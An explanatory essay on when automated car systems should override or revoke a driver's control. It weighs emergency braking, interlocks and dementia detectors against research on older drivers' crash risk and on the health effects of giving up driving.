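# When an AI system should take operational control away from a person for safety

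## What does it mean for a machine to take control away from a person?

Operational control is the power to direct what a machine does from moment to moment, such as steering a car. For most of the history of motoring, the driver had all of it, and the law still assumes this. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) contrasts this rule with what cars can now do. Cameras, radar and software let a car estimate whether its driver is coping, and brake or steer without waiting for the driver's agreement. Any AI system that shares a task with a person raises the same question of when it should override that person, or act in their place, for safety.

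In the first, a driver glances at a phone while the car ahead slows sharply. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a pre-crash safety system that then tightens the seat belt and gives a warning. If the driver is still late in braking, the system applies the brakes itself. The episode lasts several seconds, after which the driver has control again. Automatic emergency braking of this kind is now standard on almost all light vehicles, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 announcement from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

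In the second case, a 78-year-old man with dementia gets into his car and it does not start, because its software has classed him as too impaired to drive. This case is hypothetical, but technology to detect impairment and technology to stop a car from starting exist separately. Lenta.ru's *Японские машины будут выявлять деменцию у водителей* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a patent that Mazda, Subaru and Suzuki hold with the drug company Eisai and two research institutions. The patented system classes drivers as normal, mildly impaired or having dementia, partly by counting the small steering corrections they make within a single curve. It also draws on pedal use, following distance, pulse, and phone data such as how often the driver asks someone to repeat a remark. The companies have not disclosed how accurate the system is or how many drivers they tested it on, and the patent,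 as reported, covers only detection.

A different device, the alcohol interlock, prevents the engine from starting unless the driver passes a breath test. Interlocks blocked more than 336,000 attempts to start a car in 2025, according to figures from the American campaign group MADD reported in *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* (Walford, 2026).

According to the Dallas Express, a 2021 provision of American law already directs NHTSA to require systems in new cars that monitor drivers for impairment and then prevent or limit driving, and monitoring the driver's performance is one permitted method. CBT News reported in 2026 that NHTSA had issued no final rule and that no product on sale met the standard. The law is aimed at drunk driving, but some illnesses look much like drunkenness, as Cahill, Crowley and colleagues note in *Advancing a ‘Human Factors &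 Ethics Canvas’ for New Driver Assistance Technologies*, which describes their plans for a car for older drivers. A system that looks only for bad driving could therefore stop people who are ill but sober.

### From warning to revocation

The mildest thing a machine can do is warn the driver, which leaves all operational control with them. This is also a weakness, because people ignore warnings, and those who heed them need time to work out what they mean. A mistaken warning causes some annoyance and perhaps makes the driver trust the next one less.

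Soft protection goes further by resisting an action while still letting the person override it. In Inagaki and Sheridan's example, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The steering wheel becomes slightly stiffer, but the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder. Under hard protection, the car doesn't respond to the steering input for a while, however hard the driver pushes. If the danger is real, hard protection prevents more accidents because it works whether or not the driver gives way. If the sensors are wrong and the lane is free, it blocks a safe lane change that soft protection would have let the driver complete.

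Both kinds of protection stop something the person is doing, whereas in a temporary takeover the machine acts in the person's place for seconds or minutes and then hands control back. Emergency braking is the shortest form. Mazda sells a longer form, in cars that can stop themselves when the driver appears to be unconscious and then connect the occupants to a human operator (Mazda, 2024). In the company's own demonstration, the system did not trigger the first time the test driver feigned unconsciousness, so he had to do it again. In October 2026 Subaru showed test cars that steer an incapacitated driver to a safe spot at the roadside, and it plans to put the system into production by the late 2020s, according to News On Japan's *Subaru Unveils Advanced Driver Assistance System*. Such a takeover takes almost nothing from a driver who really is unconscious, because that driver has already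 lost operational control.

The line between soft and hard is less firm in practice than in the definitions, because a driver may not have time to override a system that allows it. A Japanese national project on safer vehicles adopted the guideline that drivers should be able to override any assistance system while it is acting. But Inagaki points out that a driver who disagrees with an emergency braking system would have to notice the braking, judge it wrong and override it, all within a few seconds. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect this.

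Revocation means that a person loses operational control for a long or indefinite time. It differs from the other steps in its duration, which depends on the person's condition as well as on the machine. An interlock that stops a drunk driver at midnight applies hard protection, and the driver can start the same car by the next afternoon. If the same lock were connected to a dementia detector, it would do the same thing on the first evening, but it would amount to revocation because most dementias get worse and the lock would continue to prevent the driver from starting the car.

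The burden on the person also grows the longer the intervention lasts. Braking for two seconds jolts the person, though Inagaki and Sheridan warn that a car that brakes for no reason may also be hit from behind. Such false positives, where the machine judges a safe situation unsafe, also concern regulators. NHTSA asked for data on them when it proposed moving large carmakers' deadline for meeting a stricter braking standard from 2029 to 2031. A refusal that lasts an evening means paying for a taxi or missing an appointment. One that lasts for months forces a person to rearrange shopping, medical visits and friendships, and some of what lapses may not resume afterwards.

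Whether a loss of control can be reversed matters separately from how long it lasts. Many licensing authorities suspend people who have had an epileptic seizure and restore the licence after a set period without another, so the driver can plan around a date. A person whose loss has no end date may sell the car or move house, and a later finding that the judgement was wrong will not undo that. Such a finding is also less likely, because a driver knows at once that something has gone wrong when the car brakes for a shadow, but once someone has stopped driving, there is no further driving to show that he was safe.

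Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond differently to a machine that helps them and one that forbids them to act. Inagaki and two colleagues tested both kinds of intervention on drivers in a simulator, using a computer designed never to misread the situation. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept hard protection, which blocked a lane change, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it prohibit what they want to do. Errors by the computer cannot explain the drivers' reluctance, because it made none. In real cars, such errors would give drivers a further reason to object. Revoking a person's control is also a prohibition, and a much larger one than blocking a lane change.

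Older people express a similar preference about other machines. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) cites studies of AI assistants for health and daily life in which many older users wanted to make the final decision themselves and be able to switch features off. These assistants remind people to exercise or take medicine. They don't protect pedestrians, so the preference may not fully apply to cars.

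Cahill and colleagues try to honour it as far as safety allows. Their design has three levels (no response, assistance and safety-critical intervention), and the driver normally chooses how much help to have. The car takes over if the driver is seriously impaired or incapacitated, or if a dangerous event is about to happen. The team had not yet tested the design with drivers when they published it. Their open ethical questions include how much impairment is acceptable in someone who keeps driving, and whether the driver should be able to take control back at any point. The third level easily covers a heart attack at the wheel, but it fits dementia badly because the impairment has no clear onset and there is no point at which the car could sensibly hand control back.

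### Why compare it with giving up driving?

Cars that revoke control because the driver has dementia have no track record, but people have long stopped other people from driving. Driving cessation, which means permanently stopping driving, by choice or under compulsion, is the closest human practice to revocation by a machine, and it combines features that rarely occur together.

Researchers have counted the crashes and injuries that older drivers cause and suffer, and they have tracked the health and social lives of people who stopped driving. In most other settings where someone might take a machine away from its operator, we can only guess at either the effects of leaving the operator in control or the effects of taking control away.

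The judgement is also uncertain in much the way a machine's would be. Doctors and driving examiners work from tests that pass some unsafe people and fail some safe ones. Cahill and colleagues sort older adults into nine groups, with separate groups for those who stopped driving before it was necessary and those who stopped when it was. If the tests were perfect, the only people to stop early would be those who preferred not to drive.

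Institutions have had decades to try out rules on who may drive. Lenta.ru reports that Japan requires drivers aged 75 and over to take a cognitive test when they renew their licence, and can take the licence away if they are diagnosed with dementia. Other countries rely more on doctors' reports or on drivers declaring their own illnesses, so the different approaches can be compared.

The comparison with revoking a licence is imperfect, mainly because a doctor or licensing authority makes that decision, not the vehicle. A driver can argue with the doctor, ask for a second opinion or appeal to the authority, and a named person has to answer for the decision. The process takes weeks, whereas a car could act instantly on whatever its sensors recorded. Revoking a licence also leaves the car in working order, so some people go on driving illegally and sometimes dangerously. A car that locked its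 ignition would prevent more bad driving, but it would also enforce its own mistakes more completely.

Many older people also stop driving voluntarily, often because they are already unwell. Their outcomes are therefore only indirect evidence of what would happen to people whom a machine stopped from driving against their will.

### Fitness to drive and the capacity to decide

The remark that someone "can't drive any more" may be about their fitness to drive or their decision-making capacity. Fitness to drive is the physical, visual and mental ability to drive safely. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself, in this case whether to keep driving.

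A retired teacher with advanced macular degeneration, a disease that destroys the centre of the visual field, cannot reliably see a child step off the kerb, however careful she is. She is unfit to drive. But she can explain her diagnosis, compare the price of taxis with the cost of running the car, and say why she would rather keep the car. She has capacity even though her decision may be a bad one, because capacity depends on how a person decides, not on what they choose. Clinicians assess whether she can understand the facts, apply them to herself, reason about them and state a choice. Someone with early dementia may also have capacity, for this decision or for others, and the diagnosis alone does not determine whether they do.

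The sensors in a car mostly measure how well someone drives, through signs such as steering corrections and late braking. A driver could do badly on both and still be entirely able to discuss whether to stop. The phone data in the Japanese patent come a little closer to measuring the ability to make a decision, since they include how often a driver gives off-topic answers or replies "I don't know". However, the system uses them to estimate cognitive decline in general, and the patent, as reported, includes no measure of whether a person can weigh up one important decision when someone takes the time to go through it with him. A person who loses track of a phone conversation may still be able to do that.

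### Risk to oneself and risk to others

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Soft paternalism stops people only when their choice is uninformed, involuntary or made without capacity, while hard paternalism stops them even when they choose freely and with capacity. This distinction is separate from the one between soft and hard protection, which concerns whether a person can override the machine. For example, a car could use hard protection for soft paternalist reasons by refusing to move when a high fever has left the driver confused about where he is.

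Emergency braking for the driver with the phone is clearly soft paternalism, because he does not know that the car in front has slowed and so has not chosen to hit it. The retired teacher knows about her eyesight and has decided to drive anyway, so stopping her for her own sake would be hard paternalism.

Stopping her for the sake of the child at the kerb would not be paternalism of either kind, because it would protect someone else. Cahill and colleagues make it a design principle to protect the rights of pedestrians and other road users whom an older driver's stroke or heart attack might harm. The two reasons for intervening, protecting the user and protecting others, are easier to separate away from the road. A man using a table saw alone in his garage mainly risks his own fingers, so locking him out of the saw would be almost entirely for his benefit. A trip on a public road usually endangers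 both the driver and other people, in proportions that vary with the driver, the speed and the street. Crash records can help establish how much of the danger falls on others.

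## What happens to older people's health and lives when they stop driving?

Most people who give up driving live for years afterwards. According to an estimate in *A Systematic Review of Effective Interventions and Strategies*, which covers programmes for people giving up driving, men who drive at 70 to 74 will later depend on other transport for about seven years, and women for about ten. If stopping harms them, the harm can build up over those years, and it has to be weighed against any crashes that stopping prevents. Former drivers do worse than current drivers on nearly every measure of health and social life that researchers have tried. But illness is the most common reason for stopping, so some of these people would have declined even if they had kept driving.

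### Depressive symptoms

The evidence is most consistent for depression. *Driving Cessation and Health Outcomes in Older Adults* (Chihuri, Mielenz and colleagues, 2015; journal publication 2016) reviewed 16 studies that compared former drivers with current ones, all aged 55 or over. Five of the studies could be pooled because they followed people over time and used the same questionnaire on depressive symptoms. In the pooled results, the odds of depressive symptoms were 1.91 times as high for former drivers as for current ones (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.27).

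Chihuri and colleagues write that stopping driving "almost doubled the risk" of depressive symptoms, but their figure of 1.91 is a ratio of odds, not of risks. The odds of a condition are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and when a condition is this common, the odds rise faster than the risk. In the largest of the five studies, *Changes in driving patterns and worsening depressive symptoms among older adults* (2001), 113 of the 330 people who stopped driving (34%) counted as depressed, against 888 of the 3,733 who carried on (24%). The odds are 0.52 and 0.31, a ratio of about 1.7. Starting from 24%, an odds ratio of 1.91 would bring the share of depressed people to about 37%.

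The other four studies reported differences in average scores, which the reviewers converted into odds ratios with a standard formula, ln(OR) = πd/√3, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. By the same formula, an odds ratio of 1.91 corresponds to a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, a modest shift in symptoms across the whole group. This odds ratio does not mean that stopping driving doubles the number of people with a clinical diagnosis, because the questionnaire is not a diagnostic test.

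The pooled figure also has weaknesses that its narrow interval doesn't reflect. It appears to be calculated from raw counts and group averages, so it may leave out the corrections for health that the individual studies made. In the four smaller studies, only 37, 42, 53 and 92 people had stopped driving. The reviewers describe four of the five samples as nationally representative of the United States, but their own table places one sample in New Haven and another in a single Californian county.

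More recent data point the same way. Researchers used the US National Health and Aging Trends Study, a yearly survey of people aged 65 and over, to compare 2015 drivers who stopped driving within a year with those who did not. After adjustment for social and medical differences, those who had stopped had 2.25 times the odds of screening positive for depressive symptoms at one year (95% interval 1.33 to 3.82). The gap had not closed at four years, when the odds ratio was 3.55, but the intervals are too wide to show that it grew.

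*Understanding the relationship between driving cessation and depressive symptomology in older adults* (October 2025) reviewed 19 studies, more than 80% of which found higher depressive symptoms among former drivers. The review gives little information about how long the symptoms last, because the studies did not define how long ago people had stopped driving. *The mental health outcomes of driving cessation for older people* (Liddle, Scott and colleagues, 2024) drew on 42 papers and also found links with anxiety and distress. In those papers, the size of the effect varied with people's social lives, sense of control, available transport and time since they stopped driving. Such reviews draw on overlapping literature, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than the combined number of studies suggests.

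### Care homes, memory and friends

Chihuri and colleagues could pool results only for depression, because too few studies of other outcomes were comparable. Eight of the 16 studies they reviewed found declines in physical functioning, but only one examined long-term care and two examined deaths.

The strongest link between stopping driving and long-term care comes from a study of 1,593 people in Salisbury, Maryland, *Driving status and risk of entry into long-term care in older adults* (Freeman, Gange and colleagues, 2006). Former drivers entered long-term care (retirement homes or nursing homes) at nearly five times the rate of current drivers (hazard ratio 4.85, 95% interval 3.26 to 7.21). A hazard ratio compares how fast an event happens in two groups, counting only people who haven't yet experienced it. Having no other driver in the household raised the rate by 72%, independently of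 whether the person drove. That suggests transport itself matters, because another driver can help with tasks like shopping even though the illness that made someone stop driving remains.

Kim (2026), in *Does experiencing driving-related challenges increase older adults’ likelihood of entering senior living communities?*, analyzed national data from 2011 to 2019. Of 10,953 people who began the period in private homes, 794 moved into residential care or a nursing home. With age, health and household support held constant, non-drivers had about three times the odds of moving into residential care that drivers had. Kim estimates that their odds of moving into a nursing home were about 12 times higher, but the standard error is so large that the true ratio could be close to one, which would mean little difference between the groups.

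The chance of moving was highest in the three years after a person stopped driving, then fell steadily. After 12 years, it was close to that of current drivers. Kim reads this as long-term adjustment, which may be part of the explanation. But many people who could not manage at home without a car had already left by then, so those who remained were a selected group.

Chihuri and colleagues cite an American study of 9,135 people in which former drivers' memory and thinking declined faster over ten years than active drivers' did, even after adjusting for starting scores. The adjustment helps, but one of two people with the same score may already be getting worse, and that person is more likely to stop driving. *Hitting the Brakes* (Cheng and Roque, 2025) used later waves of the same national survey to test whether a loss of social support explains the link, and found that perceived support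 from family and friends accounted for very little of it.

A Baltimore study of 398 people, also in the review, linked stopping driving to a 51% reduction in the size of people's networks of friends and relatives over 13 years. Access to other transport did not explain the difference, and the support people received from friends and family stayed the same. Those who stopped driving may have lost mostly looser acquaintances, whom they used to see by chance when they were out.

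A large relative increase in the odds of isolation can also mean only a small change in daily life. *Driving Cessation and Social Isolation in Older Adults* (2020) followed 6,916 people and found that those who had stopped driving in the past year had 2.1 times the odds of falling into a more isolated category. In a second analysis of the same people, isolation scores rose by an average of only 0.08 points after people stopped driving.

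### Does stopping cause the decline?

Poor health could confound every result above, because the same illness can cause both the end of driving and the decline that follows. Suppose a woman has a stroke in March, stops driving in April and enters a nursing home in September. A survey with yearly interviews would record that she stopped driving and then lost her independence, but the stroke might have put her in the home even if she had kept driving.

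There is good evidence that people who stop driving already differ from those who continue before they stop. Siren and Haustein interviewed Danish drivers at 69, shortly before they had to renew their licences, and again three years later. Those who let their licences lapse had poorer health at the first interview. In an American cohort of older drivers, *Associations of Self-Care Health Behaviors With Driving Cessation Among Older Drivers* found that people better able to take part in social activities were less likely to stop driving later (hazard ratio 0.92). So a poor social life can precede stopping driving as well as follow it.

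In Kim's study, drivers who avoided night driving, motorways, bad weather or driving alone had a 25% predicted chance of moving into care, compared with 23% for non-drivers who reported no serious trouble getting around. The restricted drivers still had their cars, so losing the car cannot explain their risk.

The figures on deaths are the most striking, and also the ones there is clearest reason to distrust. *Driving status and three-year mortality among community-dwelling older adults* (Edwards, Perkins and colleagues, 2009) followed 660 people and found that non-drivers were four to six times as likely as drivers to die within three years. This is probably largely because people near death tend not to drive, as it is hard to believe that losing a car multiplies the risk of death that much. *Mediators of the Association Between Driving Cessation and Mortality Among Older Adults* (O'Connor,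 Edwards and colleagues, 2014) found that non-drivers' risk of death over five years was 1.68 times that of drivers. Chihuri and colleagues note that the 2009 sample was less healthy from the outset than the 2014 one.

Yu, Kahana and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Differences in Mortality Risk After Driving Cessation*, tracked 1,000 people with an average age of 80 for ten years. Non-drivers had a 76% higher hazard of death than drivers. Health status explained all of the difference among men, but only part of it among women.

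Yu and colleagues treat health as a mediator, meaning that people who stop driving become less active and more frail, and therefore die sooner. But frailty could instead have caused them to stop driving. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it recorded driving status only once, at the start, when the non-drivers had already stopped. O'Connor and colleagues have the same difficulty. In their data, health and physical performance explained all of the difference between drivers and non-drivers in large cities and some of it in small ones. They suggest that large cities offer more alternatives to driving, which would mean that transport itself has an effect, but they did not test this directly.

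*Effects of older adult driving resumption on all-cause mortality* (Ratnapradipa, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared older people who resumed driving with those who never stopped and those who stopped for good. During the study, 25% of those who stopped for good died, against 9% of those who resumed and 6% of those who never stopped. After adjustment, the researchers found no clear difference in risk of death between those who resumed and those who never stopped. They conclude that retraining could safely prolong driving. However, people usually resume because they have recovered, from a hip operation for instance, and recovery would lower their risk of death even if they never drove again.

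### What statistical methods can remove

Researchers usually adjust for confounding, in effect comparing former and current drivers who are alike in age, sex and recorded health. In *The Risk of Functional Limitations After Driving Cessation Among Older Japanese Adults*, Hirai, Ichikawa and colleagues (2020) compared 140 people who had stopped driving with 2,704 who had not, and counted how many later died or qualified for public long-term care. The hazard ratio fell from 2.73 to 2.09 after adjustment for some fifteen characteristics, so measured differences between the groups accounted for more than a third of the excess hazard.

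The remaining excess may still be too high, because researchers cannot adjust for illnesses that no one recorded. It may also be too low. Hirai and colleagues took their measurements in 2010, after the former drivers had stopped, and adjusted for factors including how often people went out and visited friends. If losing the car keeps people at home and staying at home weakens them, this adjustment removes part of the harm the researchers wanted to find.

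The same study gives some evidence that other transport helps. Former drivers who used buses, trains or bicycles had a hazard ratio of 1.69, compared with 2.16 for those who relied entirely on lifts. But people who can still ride a bicycle are probably fitter than those who can't, and a formal test found no clear sign that other transport reduced the effect of stopping.

A more careful comparison matches former drivers with similar people who still drive. Kim, Shin and Um (2023), in *The Subjective Experiences of Driving Cessation and Life Satisfaction*, used age, sex, income, frailty and other characteristics to calculate how likely each person in a Korean survey was to have stopped driving. They then compared 65 people who had stopped with 50 drivers who had similar likelihoods. Life satisfaction averaged 14.8 among the former drivers and 16.2 among the drivers, on a scale from 5 to 25.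 The gap did not shrink after matching, which counts against the idea that these characteristics explain it. But matching can only balance characteristics the survey asked about. The survey also questioned people only once, so it cannot distinguish people who were already unhappy before they stopped driving from people who became unhappy because they stopped.

To establish the order of events, researchers have to interview the same people before and after they stop driving. Comparing people with their earlier selves controls for everything about them that stays constant, including things nobody measured, such as a lifelong tendency to gloom, but not for a stroke that happens at the same time as they stop driving. *Driving Cessation and Increased Depressive Symptoms*, one of the five studies that Chihuri and colleagues pooled, partly addresses this problem by adjusting for changes in health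 and cognition between two interviews with 1,772 drivers, three years apart. The people who had stopped still reported more depressive symptoms, and the difference was larger in men. This is some of the better evidence that stopping itself does harm, although only 42 of the drivers had stopped, and two interviews can miss a good deal of illness.

### The same people before and after

The most detailed before-and-after evidence comes from LongROAD, an American study that enrolled 2,990 drivers aged 65 to 79 at five sites and interviewed them every year for five years. *Impact of driving cessation on health-related quality of life trajectories* (Mielenz, Jia and colleagues, 2024) used data from 2,989 of them, but only 61 stopped driving permanently during the study and had interviews both before and after they stopped. The sample is unusually well educated, with 41% holding an advanced degree,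 and only 7% of the people the researchers approached agreed to join.

Their growth model describes each person's score over time as a line that may jump, and may change slope, when the person stops driving:

score = starting level + a × (years in study) + b × (1 if stopped, otherwise 0) + c × (years since stopping)

Here, a is the ordinary trend with age, b is the jump when a person stops driving, and c is the change in slope afterwards. The model also adjusts for age, sex and education. It estimates the ordinary trend partly from people who never stopped driving, so the results don't come only from comparing each person before and after stopping. Some fixed differences between the groups may therefore remain.

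| Measure | Jump on stopping, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | +3.07 | 2.09 to 3.99 |
| Anxiety | +1.26 | 0.16 to 2.30 |
| Fatigue | +2.27 | 0.93 to 3.54 |
| Pain interfering with daily life | +2.19 | 0.74 to 3.56 |
| Physical function | −4.04 | −5.09 to −3.05 |
| Ability to take part in social life | −3.58 | −4.98 to −2.14 |

These scales give a reference population an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so a 3.07-point rise in depression is about 0.3 of a standard deviation, close to what the pooled odds ratio of 1.91 implies. That rise would move someone with average symptoms to about the 62nd percentile, and the drop in physical function would move an average person down to about the 34th. Many people would notice changes of a few points, but the same average could come from a few people getting much worse or many getting slightly worse.

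Social participation was the only measure that then recovered, by 1.41 points a year (95% interval 0.36 to 2.41). At that rate people would make up the initial loss in about two and a half years. Mielenz and colleagues suggest that this is because family and friends step in. Dropout could also explain part of the recovery, because the study recorded nothing further for participants who died or withdrew, and by the fifth year it was reaching only 68% of the original group. If the most isolated people dropped out first, the average would rise even if no one's participation had increased.

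The researchers found no change in slope for depression or physical function after the jump, but with 61 people, they might easily have missed a slow recovery.

The pain results are a reason to read the other results with caution. There is no obvious reason for giving up a car to worsen someone's pain by the next yearly interview, except perhaps through extra walking. A new or worsening illness would easily explain it, and about six in ten of those who stopped gave a reason to do with a medical condition, eyesight, mobility, memory or medication. Mielenz and colleagues left vision and cognition out of the model because, they argued, adjusting for health would hide changes in health. That is reasonable for describing what happens to people around the time they stop driving, but it means the jumps include any effects of illness.

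The subgroup results are weaker still because the groups were so small. By Mielenz and colleagues' percentages, only about nine of the 61 lived in rural areas and about eight used transport other than their own driving. Rural residents had better function and fewer symptoms than urban ones both before and after stopping, but their ability to take part in social life fell steeply. People who used other transport became much more tired at first and then recovered more of their social lives. Both patterns are plausible, since a village may have no bus, and changing buses with shopping bags is tiring.

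### Independence, grief and relief

In *Transition from driving to driving-cessation*, Savoie, Voyer and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight older people and six relatives in Quebec City. The older people spoke of losing independence, freedom and spontaneity, and of always having to rely on others to get around. One expected to mourn his role as the main driver in the couple. A bus pass replaces some journeys, but not that role. *Exploring Psychosocial Dynamics Underpinning Driver Identity in an Older Adult Sample* likewise describes driving as part of some people's identity. In the interview studies that Liddle and colleagues reviewed, people described grief that came in stages, and some became stuck in it.

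Others coped well, including some in Quebec who said stopping had changed little, mainly because relatives helped. One person had doubts about their eyesight, lived near several bus routes and was pleased to save $2,000 a year on insurance and parking. By contrast, all five participants who were still driving expected stopping to affect them greatly. People may overestimate how bad it will be, or those five may have had more to lose. With only three non-drivers in the group, it is impossible to tell which.

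Relatives expressed relief most clearly. One had worried about a parent who drove near a daycare centre. But relatives also had to take over the driving and comfort the person who had lost the licence. Counting only the older driver's losses leaves out these benefits and burdens.

### Choosing to stop and being made to stop

The Quebec interviews suggest that people who stop against their will fare worse than those who choose to. One participant said it was harder to stop when other people imposed the decision, and a man who had not had time to prepare said that in his head he "wasn't ready". *Turning off the Ignition*, a review of 18 studies of people who gave up or lost their licences, also concludes that planned transitions lead to better psychological outcomes than imposed ones. That comparison is also confounded, because people with a slowly worsening eye disease have years to plan,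 whereas people who have a stroke do not, and the stroke does other damage as well.

The line between voluntary and forced driving cessation is also blurred. Choi, Mezuk and Rebok (2012), in *Voluntary and Involuntary Driving Cessation in Later Life*, asked 83 former drivers in Baltimore why they had stopped. Although 83% said it was their own decision, many of them gave reasons such as money trouble, anxiety about driving or having no car to use. A man who sells his car because he can't afford the insurance makes the decision himself but has little choice. Families also apply pressure that doesn't appear in official records.

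Formal licence revocation is rare in the data. *Driving Cessation and Dementia* reports on 145 people in an Austrian dementia registry who had stopped driving, only one of whom had lost their licence. For 136 of the 145, caregivers said that driving had become too risky. In the LongROAD sample, 67% of the 61 people who stopped driving did so voluntarily. Mielenz and colleagues give no separate results for the other 20 or so.

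Dutch researchers studied people more like those a dementia detector would stop from driving. *Adherence to driving cessation advice given to patients with cognitive impairment* compares 68 patients who had given up driving with 104 who were still driving. Those who had given up were more likely to have been advised to stop by the assessors or by authority figures. They also used alternative transport less than those still driving, so it had apparently not replaced the car. But these patients could ignore the advice and keep driving, which a locked ignition would prevent.

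Canadian researchers have found more depression among patients after doctors warned them that they might be unfit to drive, though a warning is a milder step than revoking a licence. Ko, Kalesnikava and colleagues (2021), in *A Data Science Approach to Estimating the Frequency of Driving Cessation*, searched American coroners' narratives of suicides and deaths of undetermined intent for cases that involved stopping driving or pressure to stop. They estimated 305 cases among 65,942 such deaths of people aged 55 and over between 2003 and 2017, or about one in 200. The people in these cases were more often male, rural and physically ill than others in the registry. A mention of driving in a narrative does not show that it caused the death, and the search software missed some cases and wrongly included others. Still, some of the narratives describe people who had recently learned that they could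 no longer drive, and doctors or families who deliver that news have reason to ask how the person is taking it.

Nobody has compared a large group of people who were forced to give up their licences with equally healthy people who kept theirs. Without that comparison, the existing figures could understate or overstate the harm of revocation by a machine. They include many people who had already stopped needing a car, so they may understate the harm to someone who drove every day until the ignition locked. They also include the effects of the illnesses that made people stop driving, so they may overstate the harm to a healthy driver who was stopped by mistake. That driver would suffer only the effects of losing the car, which researchers have found hardest to isolate.

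## How many injuries are prevented when unsafe drivers are stopped?

Stopping a driver prevents the harm they would have caused, minus any new harm from travelling some other way. Licensing laws often use age as a marker of how dangerous a driver is, and measured per mile it looks like a good one. In 2022, American drivers in their fifties and sixties had about 1.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Fatality Facts 2024 Older people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. The rate was 2.1 at ages 70 to 74, 5.3 at 80 to 84 and 7.9 at 85 and over, just above the 7.5 for drivers aged 16 to 19.

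The risk from older drivers is much less striking when counted per driver. According to IIHS's *Crash rates for drivers in their 70s drop below those of middle-aged drivers*, drivers in their seventies now have fewer fatal crashes per licensed driver than middle-aged drivers do. They also have fewer police-reported crashes per mile. In the National Safety Council's *Older drivers*, the fatal crash rate per licensed driver tends to fall with age up to 74 and rises only slightly from 75. In Japan, people aged 65 and over made up 24% of drivers in 2021 and caused 24% of collisions, according to *Revisiting Older Drivers' Risks of At-fault Motor Vehicle Collisions in Japan*.

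The two measures differ mainly because older people drive less, and low mileage also distorts the per-mile figures. Cox explains in *Older drivers* that people who drive little do much of it in towns, while people who drive a lot use motorways, which have far fewer crashes per mile. Suppose any driver has four crashes per million miles in town and one per million on the motorway. A woman drives 2,000 miles a year, all in town, so her rate is four crashes per million miles. Her son drives the same 2,000 miles in town plus 8,000 on the motorway, so his rate is 1.6. She looks two and a half times as dangerous as him, although they are equally safe on the same road and she is half as likely to crash in a given year.

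The yearly risk per person is the more useful figure for deciding whether to stop someone, because revoking a licence removes only the miles that person would have driven. At the rate for the oldest group, an 85-year-old who drives 3,000 miles a year would be in a fatal crash about once in 4,200 years, and would not always be at fault. Stopping drivers because of age alone would therefore take a great many people off the road for each death prevented.

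### Who gets hurt

Cox reports that older drivers have high fatal crash rates per mile mainly because they are frail, rather than because they are more likely to crash. If two drivers have identical collisions and only the 85-year-old dies, only that collision counts as a fatal crash.

The table shows who died in American crashes in 2024, by the age of a driver involved. The last column divides the deaths of people outside that driver's vehicle by the miles that drivers of that age drove in 2022, the latest year with IIHS mileage data.

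| Age of driver | Driver | Driver's passengers | Other people | Deaths of other people per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 37% | 17% | 46% | 2.3 |
| 30 to 69 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 0.7 |
| 70 and over | 57% | 13% | 30% | 1.0 |

Per mile, drivers aged 70 and over are involved in about one and a half times as many deaths of other people as drivers aged 30 to 69, and less than half as many as drivers under 30. Their own deaths per mile are about 2.7 times those of the middle group. These comparisons are rough because a crash between a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old counts in two rows, and the figures do not show who caused it. Drivers in their seventies also drove most of the miles in the bottom row, so the risk that an average 88-year-old poses to others could be well above 1.0.

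In the oldest group, 43% of those who died were not the driver. This figure includes passengers, who are often old themselves and may have accepted the lift knowing that the driver's eyesight was failing. People who had not chosen to ride with the driver, such as pedestrians and the occupants of other cars, made up 30% of the deaths.

Illness seems to be a better predictor of dangerous driving than age. California's licensing agency (California DMV, 2021) compared drivers in general with those who came to its attention in 2007 over conditions such as lapses of consciousness, mental illness or drug use. After it controlled for age and sex, the second group's crash risk was 2.8 to 13.3 times as high, depending on the condition. Some of these drivers may have come to the agency's attention because they crashed, which would inflate the ratios, but the difference in risk is far larger than the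 one between drivers aged 60 and 75.

### Warnings from doctors in Ontario

The largest study of what happens when doctors intervene comes from Ontario, Canada. Doctors there have had a legal duty since 1968 to report patients who are medically unfit to drive, but few did so until 2006, when the province began paying them $36.25 per case (Emery 2012, *Warnings to at-risk drivers reduce vehicle crashes*). The government then sent each reported patient a warning letter.

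Redelmeier and colleagues (2012), in *Physicians' Warnings for Unfit Drivers and the Risk of Trauma from Road Crashes*, followed 100,075 patients whom 6,098 doctors warned about their fitness to drive between April 2006 and December 2009. They counted crashes in which the patient was driving and needed emergency hospital care afterwards. Utah CNA Training's *Docs Can Prevent Car Crashes Among Elderly* (2012), a reprint of a medical news report, gives the fullest account of the results. The crash rate fell by 45% (95% interval 36 to 52), from 4.76 per 1,000 patients a year in the three years before the warning (1,430 crashes) to 2.73 in the year after it (273 crashes). The new rate was still higher than the 1.98 per 1,000 among Ontario's drivers in general.

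The absolute reduction was 2.03 crashes per 1,000 patients, so doctors had to warn about 490 people to prevent one such crash in the following year. If the effect lasted five years, the figure would be closer to 100, but the researchers followed patients for only one year. They also counted only crashes that injured the patient. The total benefit may be larger, because warnings may also have prevented crashes that would have injured someone else, such as a cyclist, but not the driver.

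Redelmeier estimated that only 10% to 30% of the warnings led to a suspended licence, and added that "not all suspended drivers stop driving". If the suspensions produced the entire benefit, about 50 to 150 people lost their licences for each crash prevented in a year. If the letters also prevented some crashes, by persuading people to drive less or take their medication, each suspension prevented fewer on average. The researchers had no data on how much anyone drove before or after the warning.

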